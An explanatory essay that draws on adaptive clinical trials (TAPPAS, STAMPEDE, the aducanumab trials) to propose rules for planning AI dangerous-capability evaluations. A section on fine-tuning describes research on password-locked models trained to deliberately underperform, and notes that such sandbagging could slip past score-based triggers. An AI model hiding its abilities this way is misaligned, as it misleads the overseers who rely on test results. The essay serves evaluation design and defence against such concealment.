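If the drug works equally well in everyone, the option to narrow lowers power by eight percentage points, because the final test has to correct for the option even when nobody uses it. The adaptive trial also takes about five months longer. It has more power than the fixed trial only when the two groups differ a lot, so Mehta and colleagues recommend including the option only if there is a strong prior reason to expect a difference. Data from twelve patients were weak evidence by that standard.

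They also argue that the real benefit appears after the interim analysis. In the middle row, power rises to 81% in the enrichment zone and 84% in the promising zone, against 71% for the fixed trial. This comparison is too generous to the adaptive design, since a fixed trial with equally promising early data would also have a better than average chance of success. Overall power is a fairer comparison, and it is almost the same for both designs in that row.

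A positive average can also hide a group that gets no benefit. In the bottom row, the drug does nothing for non-cutaneous patients, yet about 37% of the simulated trials succeed in the full population, and only about 22% succeed after narrowing to cutaneous disease. ICH wants the plan to specify what result in the non-targeted patients would justify claiming a benefit for everyone.

### How the trial ended

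On 12 April 2019, TRACON Pharmaceuticals, the developer of TRC105, announced that it had stopped the trial for futility on the monitoring committee's recommendation. Jones, Ravi and colleagues reported results for 123 randomised patients in *Efficacy and Safety of TRC105 Plus Pazopanib vs Pazopanib Alone* (2022). Median progression-free survival was 4.2 months with the combination and 4.3 months with pazopanib alone, with a hazard ratio of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.84). In the 64 patients with cutaneous disease, the hazard ratio was 1.07 (0.43 to 2.67).

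The formula above gives a conditional power below 1% for a hazard ratio of 0.98 after 45 events. Cutaneous patients showed no sign of a benefit either, so the trial would fall in the unfavourable zone, where the written rule was to enrol 70 more people. But the design also gave the committee an informal option to stop for futility based on its clinical judgment.

Jones and colleagues, who include two of the trial's designers, conclude that the adaptive design worked well. Stopping early spared about 30 people (half of those still to enrol) a treatment that seemed to add side effects and no benefit, but a conventional trial with a futility check could have done the same. The trial never used its option to narrow its population. It also didn't settle whether cutaneous patients respond differently, since the confidence interval for that group still includes the hoped-for 0.55.

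### Choosing the better group and testing it on the same data

Choosing the better-looking population halfway through a trial and then testing it without a correction, which FDA warns against, does measurable damage. Suppose that the drug is useless, that half of all patients belong to the subgroup, and that the trial has 400 places. After 200 patients, the team compares the effect in the subgroup with the effect in everyone. If the subgroup looks better, all 200 remaining places go to it. The final test then covers 300 people, including the 100 early subgroup patients whose lucky results led the team to choose the subgroup.

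In trials that narrow this way, the chance of a false success is about 4.2%. It stays at 2.5% in trials that continue with everyone, so the overall Type I error is about 3.4%. The estimated effect in the subgroup will also be too high on average.

That damage comes from just one subgroup, which the team named in advance. A team that searched ten separate subgroups of a finished trial for a p-value below 0.025 would have a 22% chance of finding one even if the drug were useless. A statistician could correct for the ten if they were listed from the start, but not for an open-ended search. ICH therefore wants the plan to name every population that the interim analysis might select.

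The definitions also have to be exact. TAPPAS classified tumours of the skin and scalp as cutaneous and those that began just beneath the skin as non-cutaneous. A team that could reclassify the second type after seeing the results could choose between two versions of the subgroup. For a characteristic measured on a scale, such as the level of a protein, ICH wants the cut-off justified at the planning stage.

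Jones and colleagues report a later, unplanned analysis that gave more weight to late progression and favoured the combination after 3.5 months (p = 0.02). They still concluded, rightly, that the drug had not improved progression-free survival.

### Concentrating an AI test on one family of tasks

AI testers face a similar choice after first running a model on a set of tasks. The model may do fairly well at attacking websites but fail at cryptography, and the testers have limited time to improve its tools and prompts. It is unclear whether any published AI evaluation has a written rule for this choice, so the comparison with TAPPAS is inferred from the trial methods.

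In this analogy, tasks correspond to patients, further elicitation to the treatment, and the rise in the pass rate to the effect. Partial success is the marker, because a model that gets halfway through a task may need only a better tool to finish it. The effect can be diluted here too. If better elicitation adds 20 points in one of four equally sized task families and nothing in the others, the overall score rises by five points, and testers need roughly 16 times as many tasks to detect the change.

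Suppose a suite has five families of 40 tasks each. On the first pass, the model solves 12 tasks in web attacks, six in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), two in cryptography, and none in network intrusion or memory corruption. Its overall score is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The testers spend their remaining time improving the scaffold for web attacks. They then freeze it and run it on 60 new web tasks, of which the model solves 33.

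The testers can now say that the model solves about 55% of web tasks like these, give or take 13 points. If the capability threshold concerns web attacks, that estimate may be enough for a safety decision. They can't report 55% as the score for the whole suite. They also can't pool all the runs and report 53 out of 260, or 20%, because web tasks now make up 38% of the runs instead of a fifth. With the original weights, the figure is 15%, which is a fair summary of the best set-up found for each family as long as the testers explain that they did less work on four of the five families.

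The testers also can't conclude that the model is unable to break into networks. A model with a true pass rate of 7% would fail 40 tasks in a row about 5% of the time, and a better scaffold might raise that rate. The largest false negatives may be in the families with no successes, since long tasks such as AISI's simulated network attack can seem beyond a model that has a small token budget. The first pass therefore needs a large token budget and partial credit. Testers could also reserve perhaps a fifth of the remaining effort for the other families, as the FDA encourages trials to include some patients without the marker.

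Mehta and colleagues describe enrichment as a last resort, for use only when the full population looks unpromising. Testers might similarly narrow the suite only if the model seems unlikely to reach the threshold on the whole suite and earns at least, say, 20% partial credit on one listed family. If it earns less than that on every family, they would spread the remaining effort evenly. Without a written rule, a developer who wanted a low score could put all the extra work into the family where the model was least likely to improve.

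The tester must also set the list of families before the first run if those early results will count towards the final score. Suppose eight of the 12 web successes involved login pages. A tester who then made login attacks a separate family and included those eight would be selecting tasks because the model had solved them. New login tasks would give an unbiased score even if the tester noticed the family only afterwards, but readers would need to know how narrow the family was and why the tester chose it.

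## Adding arms during a trial: STAMPEDE and the decision to fine-tune

STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial run mainly in Britain, added treatments that nobody had planned to test when it opened. The first patient joined in October 2005. Recruitment closed on 31 March 2023, according to Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at hormone therapy with other treatments for prostate cancer*, and nearly 12,000 men took part, according to the podcast Trial Talk. AI testers face a similar choice when they consider fine-tuning a model because prompts and tools have not brought out an ability. The fine-tuned version is in effect a new arm, and the testers may not know at the outset whether they will need it.

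All the men in STAMPEDE had advanced or high-risk prostate cancer and were starting long-term hormone therapy, the standard care. The control group received only standard care. Five treatment groups received standard care plus docetaxel (a chemotherapy drug), zoledronic acid (which protects bones), celecoxib (an anti-inflammatory), or zoledronic acid combined with one of the other two. A computer assigned two men to the control group for every one it assigned to each treatment group.

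Sharing a control group saves patients. Suppose that a trial has N patients and k drugs, and assigns a fraction p of the patients to the control group. The variance of each comparison between a drug and the control is then proportional to

$$\frac{k}{N(1-p)} + \frac{1}{Np}$$

For a fixed number of patients, the comparisons between each drug and the control are most precise when the control group is √k times as large as each drug group, where k is the number of drugs. With four drugs and 600 patients, the best split is 200 controls and 100 patients on each drug. Four separate trials would need about 1,070 patients for the same precision. STAMPEDE had five treatment groups, and √5 is about 2.2, so its two-to-one ratio was close to ideal.

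### Dropping weak arms in stages

Men in the control group lived for a median of almost six years, so waiting for deaths would have kept weak treatments in the trial for a long time. The early analyses instead used failure-free survival, the time until a man's cancer progressed, his PSA (a blood marker) rose by a set amount, or he died of prostate cancer. *Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) gives the rules for each comparison with the control group.

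| Look | When it takes place | Hazard ratio needed to continue | Chance that a useless drug passes this look alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 114 control patients have had a failure | Below 1.00 | 50% |
| Second | 215 failures | Below 0.92 | 25% |
| Third | 334 failures | Below 0.89 | 10% |
| Final | 400 control patients have died | Significant benefit in survival | 2.5% |

The timing of each interim analysis depended only on events in the control group, so the team could predict the dates without learning whether any drug was working.

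*Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* explains that the early looks could remove a drug but could not declare it effective. For a drug that has no effect on progression or survival, they reduce the overall chance of a false success to about 1.3%. But a drug that delays progression without prolonging life would tend to pass all three looks, so the final test still needs its own 2.5% limit on the chance of a false success. The early looks also reduce power from 90% to 83%, because a useful drug can do badly early on by chance.

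All five treatments passed the first look in March 2010. At the second, with data on 2,043 men, celecoxib had a hazard ratio of 0.98 and missed the cut-off of 0.92. On 6 April 2011 the trial's steering committee stopped recruitment to both celecoxib groups, and staff switched off assignment to them that afternoon. There was no clear evidence that the drug did harm. At the third look, even a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.90, an estimate in its favour, would have missed the stricter cut-off.

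The team could act this quickly because it had prepared. Before the first look at the data, the two oversight committees met to discuss how they would respond to hypothetical results. Staff had drafted several versions of the patient information sheet, and the regulator had confirmed in writing that dropping an arm was part of the approved design. The committee released the comparison of celecoxib with the control group, but withheld the results for celecoxib plus zoledronic acid because people could have used them to guess how the remaining zoledronic acid groups were doing. In the next four full weeks, 42 men joined the trial, compared with 47 in the four weeks before.

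### How abiraterone joined

Abiraterone blocks an enzyme that prostate tumours use to make male hormones. In March 2010, while another trial was testing the drug in men with late-stage disease, the STAMPEDE team approached the manufacturer, Janssen, about giving it to men just starting hormone therapy. Cancer Research UK organised a scientific review that July. The plan to add the drug depended on the late-stage trial succeeding, and in April 2011 that trial reported a hazard ratio for death of 0.65. STAMPEDE began assigning men to abiraterone on 15 November 2011, when 83 of its 104 hospitals and clinics had the necessary approvals.

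The reason for adding abiraterone came from outside the trial, so the ICH definition would not count the addition as an adaptation, although it would count the removal of celecoxib. The addition was also less risky statistically, because nobody chose the drug in response to a chance result in STAMPEDE. Among other things, the team required a new drug to be licensed or close to it and to pass independent review, and the question had to still be relevant when the results arrived. A new arm also could not slow the existing comparisons too much, which was possible because about 700 men were joining each year instead of the planned 500.

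Results for the original arms came first. *Addition of docetaxel, zoledronic acid, or both to first-line long-term hormone therapy* (James, Sydes and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,962 men assigned up to March 2013. The abiraterone result followed a year later in *Abiraterone for Prostate Cancer Not Previously Treated with Hormone Therapy* (James, de Bono and colleagues, 2017), which compared 1,917 men assigned up to January 2014.

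| Added treatment | Men treated | Men in control group | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) | Survival, treatment against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docetaxel | 592 | 1,184 | 0.78 (0.66 to 0.93) | Median 81 months against 71 |
| Zoledronic acid | 593 | 1,184 | 0.94 (0.79 to 1.11) | No clear difference |
| Docetaxel and zoledronic acid | 593 | 1,184 | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.97) | Median 76 months against 71 |
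| Abiraterone (with prednisolone, a steroid) | 960 | 957 | 0.63 (0.52 to 0.76) | 83% alive after three years against 76% |

Severe side effects or other serious medical events were more common with both successful drugs. They affected 52% of men on docetaxel, compared with 32% of their controls, and 47% of men on abiraterone, compared with 33% of theirs. Docetaxel became part of standard care for men fit enough to take it. *Incorporating Biomarker Stratification into STAMPEDE* describes later additions to the trial, including radiotherapy for men whose cancer had spread, metformin (a diabetes drug) and oestradiol absorbed through the skin.

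### Why a new arm needs new controls

When STAMPEDE added abiraterone, it already had six years of control patients. The team excluded them from the abiraterone comparison and included only men who joined from November 2011 onwards and could have received either treatment. The amendment that added the drug also made radiotherapy compulsory for most men whose cancer had not spread, because other trials had found that it prolonged life, and required a biopsy for some men who had not previously needed one. Later patients might therefore live longer than earlier ones whichever group they joined, which would have biased a comparison with the earlier controls.

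Suppose better care raises three-year survival from 70% among early patients to 76% among later ones, and a new drug does nothing. The trial has 1,000 men on the drug, 1,000 controls who joined alongside them and 1,000 earlier controls. If the analysis pools all the controls, survival is 76% on the drug and 73% in the control group. The standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so the chance of a false success is about 43% instead of 2.5%.

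FDA's revised draft guidance from June 2026, *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development*, therefore recommends that the main analysis use only "concurrently eligible" controls, meaning people who joined while the drug was open to new patients and could have received it. If a drug is unsafe for people with weak kidneys, controls with weak kidneys do not count, even if they joined on the same day as the others. FDA warns that statistical adjustments for time may not remove the bias from older controls. It allows exceptions where patients are scarce, as in rare diseases, but wants the sponsor to agree on them with the agency before the trial starts. Otherwise a sponsor could see that the current controls did unusually well and then add older ones.

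The same problem arises when comparing two arms with each other. Abiraterone's hazard ratio of 0.63 and docetaxel's 0.78 come from different control groups. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.81, which suggests that abiraterone reduces the risk of death by about a fifth relative to docetaxel. Sydes, Spears and colleagues (2018), in *Adding abiraterone or docetaxel to long-term hormone therapy for prostate cancer*, instead compared the 566 men who joined one group or the other during the 17 months when both were open. The hazard ratio for death was 1.16 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.65), slightly in docetaxel's favour, but the interval is too wide to show which drug is better. Abiraterone delayed treatment failure for longer, but the direct comparison gave no sign of the survival advantage suggested by the separate results.

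### What a master protocol fixes in advance

A master protocol covers several substudies, each of which evaluates one drug in one disease or type of patient. The protocol cannot specify a drug that nobody has yet proposed, but it can fix how any new drug will enter the trial and be judged. When STAMPEDE added abiraterone, the new comparison used the same outcomes, cut-offs and error rates as the original five comparisons. The hospitals, visit schedule, randomisation system and oversight committees were already in place.

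The details of each new arm then go into an amendment. FDA wants the sponsor to submit a new substudy at least 30 days before it begins, along with a copy of the protocol with every change marked. In August 2026, industry and patient groups asked for changes to the draft guidance, and a group representing trial sites questioned whether parts of it were practical (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance*).

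A shared control group can also cause several errors at once. If the controls happen to do badly, every drug will look better than it is. Sharing controls makes a false success for at least one drug less likely than in separate trials, but it makes false successes for several drugs together more likely. For STAMPEDE's docetaxel and zoledronic acid groups, James and colleagues put the chance of at least one false success at no more than 6.75%. FDA generally does not ask sponsors to correct for testing several different drugs, because each could have had its own trial. It does generally expect a correction across several doses of one drug, because these are closely related questions. Several fine-tuned versions of one AI model resemble several doses of one drug, so testers who claim an ability based on the best version should correct for the number they tried.

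An AI model's old results may not be safe to reuse as a control, because the rest of the test may have changed even though the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) have not. Suppose that a model solves 20% of tasks in March, and a fine-tuned version with an improved scaffold solves 38% in May. If the testers rerun the original model with the May scaffold and it solves 31%, fine-tuning added about seven points and the scaffold added the other eleven. The 38% is still the figure to compare with a capability threshold, but the seven points are a better guide to whether more fine-tuning would be worthwhile. If a test task closely resembles one of the fine-tuning examples, the testers should remove it from the results of both versions, which is the counterpart of FDA's rule about eligibility.

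### When fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability

Fine-tuning can sometimes bring out an ability that prompts cannot, for example when a model is deliberately underperforming. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained language models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

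Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered the locked ability. Training on one task could also unlock others, including some locked with a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers) also often worked, but less reliably. This lower reliability is a serious limitation for safety testing, because testers may be unable to demonstrate an ability that exceeds their own.

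*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested a lock that was harder to undo. Good prompts could still recover the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it. Both experiments used locks that researchers had trained into models much weaker than today's. They are good evidence that a score from prompting alone can be too low, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning would defeat concealment by a more capable model.

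Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. If ten demonstrations raise its pass rate from 5% to 60%, it probably had most of the ability already, but if the same rise takes 50,000 solved examples, the training may have created the ability. Testers could give an older, weaker model the same training to see how much it learns. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it to gain new abilities as well as to use existing ones, so a safety test of such a model should count both, but a test for deliberate underperformance needs to separate them.

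### How exact are the companies' triggers?

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks for identifying and managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria, many based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict what they will do or tell whether they have kept a commitment.

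G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, is one of the twelve, and its 2025 framework specifies when to fine-tune. The company first runs preliminary tests. If these cannot rule out a hazardous ability, it runs deeper tests that include fine-tuning and tool use. The order is clear, and the company commits to running the deeper tests rather than just considering them. The weak point is the phrase "cannot rule out", because two teams could disagree about whether the same score rules out the ability.

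In the framework's one concrete test, G42 presumes that its model is below the danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold. Readers can check that comparison, but it is fair only if the testers worked equally hard on both models. A G42 model with a poor scaffold could score below a rival with a good one and so never be given the deeper tests.

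A confidence interval would make the trigger for fine-tuning more exact. For example, the plan could require fine-tuning whenever the upper end of the 95% interval for the pass rate reaches 30%. With 100 preliminary tasks, 21 passes would trigger it. With only 20 tasks, two passes would be enough, because the interval is wider when there are fewer tasks. A company that wanted to avoid fine-tuning would therefore have a reason to run a larger preliminary test, whereas a less exact rule might tempt it to run a smaller one.

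Any trigger based on the score could also miss a password-locked model, which would do badly in the preliminary tests, so testers would stop just when fine-tuning was most likely to change the result. STAMPEDE's lenient first cut-off, which dropped a drug only if it looked no better than the control, suggests a partial remedy. Testers could likewise skip fine-tuning only after a very low score with few refusals. They could still do one small fine-tuning run on every new model, which would take little compute compared with training the model.

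Outsiders also need to see when a trigger changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without logs of the changes it was hard to tell a reasonable update from a retreat. Marked-up amendments like those FDA requests would provide those logs. Exact wording also matters legally. A Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it will be hard to prove that a company violated a trigger if nobody can say when it applies.

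### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

For some models, the type of release can prompt the decision to fine-tune. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models, which anyone could download and modify. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers or add new safeguards to it, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model before release to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it.

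In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with those of other open-weight models and leading closed models, including OpenAI's o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one question was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's policy treats a model as a serious risk in these areas. The other was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

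Even after this training, the model did worse overall than o3, which was below the High level. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High capability in either area. The model might have slightly increased the biology capability available from open models, but on most of the biology tests another open model already scored about as well or better. Wallace and colleagues say that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

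The comparison with o3 resembles G42's presumption, but it is stronger because OpenAI made it after fine-tuning. It still depends on how well OpenAI did the fine-tuning. OpenAI described its training methods as field-leading, so most attackers at the time would probably have done no better, but attackers can keep the weights for years and apply methods that did not exist in 2025. The company also stood to benefit from a low score, and its own staff did both the training and the formal review. The comparison with other open models goes out of date sooner because it measures what the release would add on a particular date, and stronger open models have appeared since.

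### What a fine-tuning rule has to state

A registered plan could treat fine-tuning as a future arm under a master protocol. The testers would have to specify in advance what would trigger fine-tuning, what data it would use, the compute limit and who would do the work, but they would not need to know exactly what training the model will need.

The trigger can combine the type of release with the preliminary results. For example, testers might always fine-tune a model whose weights will become public. They might fine-tune other models if the confidence interval reaches the threshold or the model refuses more than 5% of the tasks. These numbers are illustrative, and testers would need to justify and simulate their own.

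The plan also has to state where the training examples will come from and the maximum number, and keep them separate from the test set. A team that wants a low score could choose examples that are too easy or have little to do with the threat, so it would help if someone with no stake in the result approved them before training starts. If the testers find midway that they need a different kind of example, they can add it through a dated amendment, as STAMPEDE added abiraterone.

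The compute ceiling should depend on the threat. A plan concerned with small criminal groups might allow $20,000 of training, while one concerned with a government stealing the weights might allow many times more. As with token budgets, the result is a lower bound if the score is still rising at the ceiling. The plan should also limit the number of separate training runs and, as with scaffolds, have the testers choose the best version on the development set.

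Finally, the plan should specify who will train the model, who will score it and what will happen to the dangerous version afterwards. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. The people best placed to train the model usually work for the developer, which is a reason to have someone else score it.

### Outside testers usually cannot fine-tune

Developers often give outside testers only black-box access: they can send prompts and read the answers but cannot see or change the model's internal workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify fine-tuning as white-box access, the deepest of their three levels. Testing time is also short. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, which leaves little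 time to prepare data, train a model and rerun the tests.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because an outsider who can fine-tune a model may learn how to remove its safeguards, and a leak could help attackers. Arranging secure access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. An outsider can also use some of the deeper methods through a controlled interface, without holding a copy of the weights.

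The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it concretely. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access matches the code's lowest standard, and that white-box access suits models with a large jump in capability or cases where the decision to release depends on the results. If regulators accept that reading, a developer could comply with the code for a minor update without letting outsiders fine-tune the model. That seems reasonable if outsiders have already tested the model thoroughly, but not if they could only prompt its earlier versions.

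If a developer will not let outsiders train its model, an outsider could write the fine-tuning plan, supply the examples and keep the test tasks secret. The developer would then do the training and give the outsider black-box access to the resulting version. The developer could still do the training badly, by accident or on purpose, so the outsider could ask it to run the same procedure on a password-locked model whose hidden ability the outsider already knows. If the procedure failed to recover that ability, a low score for the new model would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

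## When a planned rule misfires: the aducanumab trials

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because a futility rule written in advance predicted that both would fail. Later that year, after analysing more data, Biogen announced that one of them had succeeded.

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had the same design and ran at 348 sites in 20 countries. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1,638 patients in EMERGE and 1,647 in ENGAGE received at least one infusion of a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where higher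 scores are worse. Biogen wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a point. After a planned review of how much the scores varied, like the one in the eliprodil trial, the target rose from 450 to 535 patients per group.

The drug can cause swelling in the brain, especially in people with a gene variant called ApoE ε4, which about two-thirds of the patients had. Biogen at first set the high dose at 6 mg per kilogram of body weight for these carriers and 10 for everyone else. In March 2017, after seeing results from an earlier study, it amended the protocol to raise the carriers' dose to 10 as well. The sites took about 18 months to implement the change. ENGAGE was about 200 patients ahead of EMERGE by then, so the change affected fewer of its patients. Alzforum's *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure?* reports that, across both trials, 18% of those who enrolled before the amendment received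 the full course of fourteen doses at 10 mg per kilogram, compared with 49% of those who enrolled after it.

### Conditional power and the assumption behind it

Biogen's futility rule, like the zones in TAPPAS, used conditional power, the estimated chance of a significant final result. The calculation needs an assumption about patients who have not yet finished:

$$CP = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}\,z + (1-t)\,\theta - 1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

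The symbols z and Φ mean the same as in the TAPPAS formula, and t is the fraction of the data collected. The new term, θ, is the average z a complete trial would produce if the drug worked in all patients as well as the team assumes it will in the remaining ones. The TAPPAS formula is based on the assumption that the current trend will continue, which means setting θ to z/√t.

Biogen planned to consider the trials futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. It estimated the future effect from the two trials combined, because averaging two identical trials should give a less noisy estimate than either alone. The interim analysis covered patients who could have completed 78 weeks by 26 December 2018, about half the patients in each trial. Patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. The average effect was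 close to zero, and the trials met the futility criteria. Biogen followed the monitoring committee's recommendation and stopped both trials on 21 March 2019.

When Biogen later recalculated conditional power using each trial's own data, the high dose had a 59% chance of success in EMERGE and a 0% chance in ENGAGE. Under that calculation, the trials would have continued. The table shows how much EMERGE's conditional power depends on the assumption used. Of the table's figures, only the 59% is published. The others are approximations derived from it by treating the interim analysis as exactly halfway through the trial, which gives a z of about 1.5.

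| Assumed effect in EMERGE's remaining patients | θ | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 10% |
| The average of the two trials so far | 0.2 | 13% |
| The same as in EMERGE so far | 2.1 | 59% |
| The half-point benefit that Biogen designed the trial to detect | 3.2 | 85% |

Pooling works well if the trials differ only a little. By the same approximation, two trials of an equally effective drug would differ this much only about one time in twenty. A rule could have required the statisticians to check for such a gap and, if they found one, to calculate conditional power separately for each trial. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the assumptions at the time.

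The rule also assumed that the drug would work about as well in later patients as in earlier ones. But to finish 78 weeks by the cut-off date, a patient had to start by the end of June 2017, only three months after Biogen raised the dose. The interim data therefore came mostly from people who had enrolled under the old dosing plan. *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022) criticises Biogen for changing the dose without revising the futility rule.

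Emerson also found the criterion stated in two ways. In one version, the trials were futile if the chance that both would succeed was below 20%. In the other, they were futile only if each trial's own chance of success was below 20%. With chances of 59% and 0%, the trials would stop under the first version but continue under the second.

### How strict a futility rule should be

Emerson would have stopped the trials only if conditional power was below 1.5% in both. A simple example of why the stopping rule matters is a single trial with 90% power, one futility check halfway through, and conditional power calculated from the current trend.

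| Stop halfway if conditional power is | Trials of a useless drug that stop | Trials of a drug that works as hoped that stop | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no check) | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Below 1.5% | 62% | 2% | 89% |
| Below 20% | 83% | 9% | 85% |

The 20% rule spares more patients from a useless treatment, but it reduces power by five percentage points. About half of the good drugs it stops would have succeeded. The lower limit spares fewer patients but barely reduces power. Biogen's rule was more cautious than the last row suggests, because it applied only if every dose in both trials looked unpromising.

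A futility rule can be binding or nonbinding. With a binding rule, the trial must stop if it meets the criteria. Some trials of useless drugs will then stop before they can succeed by chance, so the statistician can relax the final test a little. For example, if a trial always stops when z is below 1 at the halfway point, it can declare success at a final z of 1.85 instead of 1.96 and still have a Type I error rate of 2.5%. But if the committee continues the trial anyway, the error rate rises to about 3.2%. The FDA warns that it will probably treat a trial that continues past a binding rule as a failure, whatever the final result.

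With a nonbinding rule, the final threshold stays at 1.96 and the committee may continue the trial without raising the error rate above 2.5%. ICH generally recommends nonbinding rules because the decision to stop may depend on side effects or other outcomes that the rule leaves out. FDA says they are often appropriate and that some monitoring committees prefer them.

Biogen had planned no early test for success and had not relaxed the final one, so continuing EMERGE would not have increased the chance of a false positive. The committee and the company could have departed from the rule but did not. Emerson would also have looked at the almost three months of data that had arrived between the cut-off date and Biogen's decision to act. Stopping was hard to undo because all dosing ended after the announcement.

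### What the later data showed

The final analysis used data collected up to the day before the announcement, which gave it 65% more observations than the futility analysis. Biogen excluded later data because news of the failure might have influenced patients and doctors.

| Trial | Difference from placebo at week 78, high dose (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Decline compared with placebo |
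|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | −0.39 | −0.69 to −0.09 | 0.012 | 22% less |
| ENGAGE | 0.03 | −0.26 to 0.33 | 0.833 | 2% more |

Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, many of them Biogen employees, conclude that the futility analysis made inaccurate predictions. That is fair for EMERGE, but it doesn't settle whether stopping was a mistake. Averaging the two final results gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a confidence interval from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03. If the drug does nothing, EMERGE's positive result was due to chance and stopping was the right decision.

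Biogen attributed the disagreement to fewer ENGAGE patients having received the full high dose. According to the review *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease*, 29% of patients reached full dosing in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE. If the benefit were proportional to those shares, ENGAGE should have shown a benefit of about 0.30 points, slightly outside its confidence interval. The difference in dosing may have contributed, but it seems too small to be the whole explanation. Comparing only the fully dosed patients with placebo, a kind of analysis Emerson calls dubious, does not solve the problem either, because people who can tolerate fourteen high doses may differ from those who cannot.

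FDA staff disagreed about the trials. Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab* reports that the agency's briefing document described EMERGE as persuasive despite ENGAGE, while the agency's statistical reviewers dissented and called for a new trial. The statisticians were not scheduled to present their review when FDA's outside advisers met on 6 November 2020, but the advisers had read it and found it convincing, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. One adviser voted that EMERGE, viewed on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked, eight voted that it did not, and two were uncertain (BioSpace, 2020). No adviser voted that EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness given the other studies, ten voted that it could not, and one was undecided, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s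 candidate* (2020).

FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which can rest on a biological marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The marker was the reduction in amyloid, which Emerson argues nobody had validated. Several advisers resigned. In December 2021 EMA recommended against approval in Europe, and in April 2022 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in randomised trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

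The company therefore never got a clear answer to the question that EMERGE and ENGAGE were designed to settle. Emerson argues that if the drug is useless, the FDA should not have approved it, and if it works, poor trial design greatly delayed a proper approval.

### Unplanned changes

The guidance treats an unplanned change differently depending on what prompted it. If someone compares the treatment groups halfway through the trial and notices that dropping an arm or changing the main outcome would help, the usual error rates may no longer hold. FDA strongly discourages companies from making such a change without consulting the agency first, unless patients' safety requires it.

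A change based only on outside information does not affect the validity of the statistics, and the FDA says it will often accept one. The higher dose in EMERGE and ENGAGE seems to be such a change, since the reason for it came from an earlier study. Raising the dose also could not make a useless drug look effective, because a larger dose of a useless drug still does nothing. The problem was that the early patients' results became a poor predictor of the later patients' results. A team that amends a trial therefore needs to simulate the remaining decision rules again, even when the amendment leaves the Type I error unchanged.

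It can be hard to prove that a change to a trial was based only on outside information. If a company raises the dose after a new outside study appears, but someone at the company has already seen weak interim results, regulators cannot tell which prompted the change. FDA gives this as a reason for keeping comparative results from the company, in addition to the concern that knowing them can affect how people run the trial.

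### Who sees the interim results

In EMERGE and ENGAGE, statisticians and programmers at an outside company, IQVIA, carried out the futility analysis, and a monitoring committee of neurologists and statisticians reviewed it. ICH recommends this separation for adaptive trials. Under its guidance, the statisticians who prepare the reports should not sit on the committee or do other work on the trial, and people with access to the results should generally come from outside the sponsor and have no conflict of interest.

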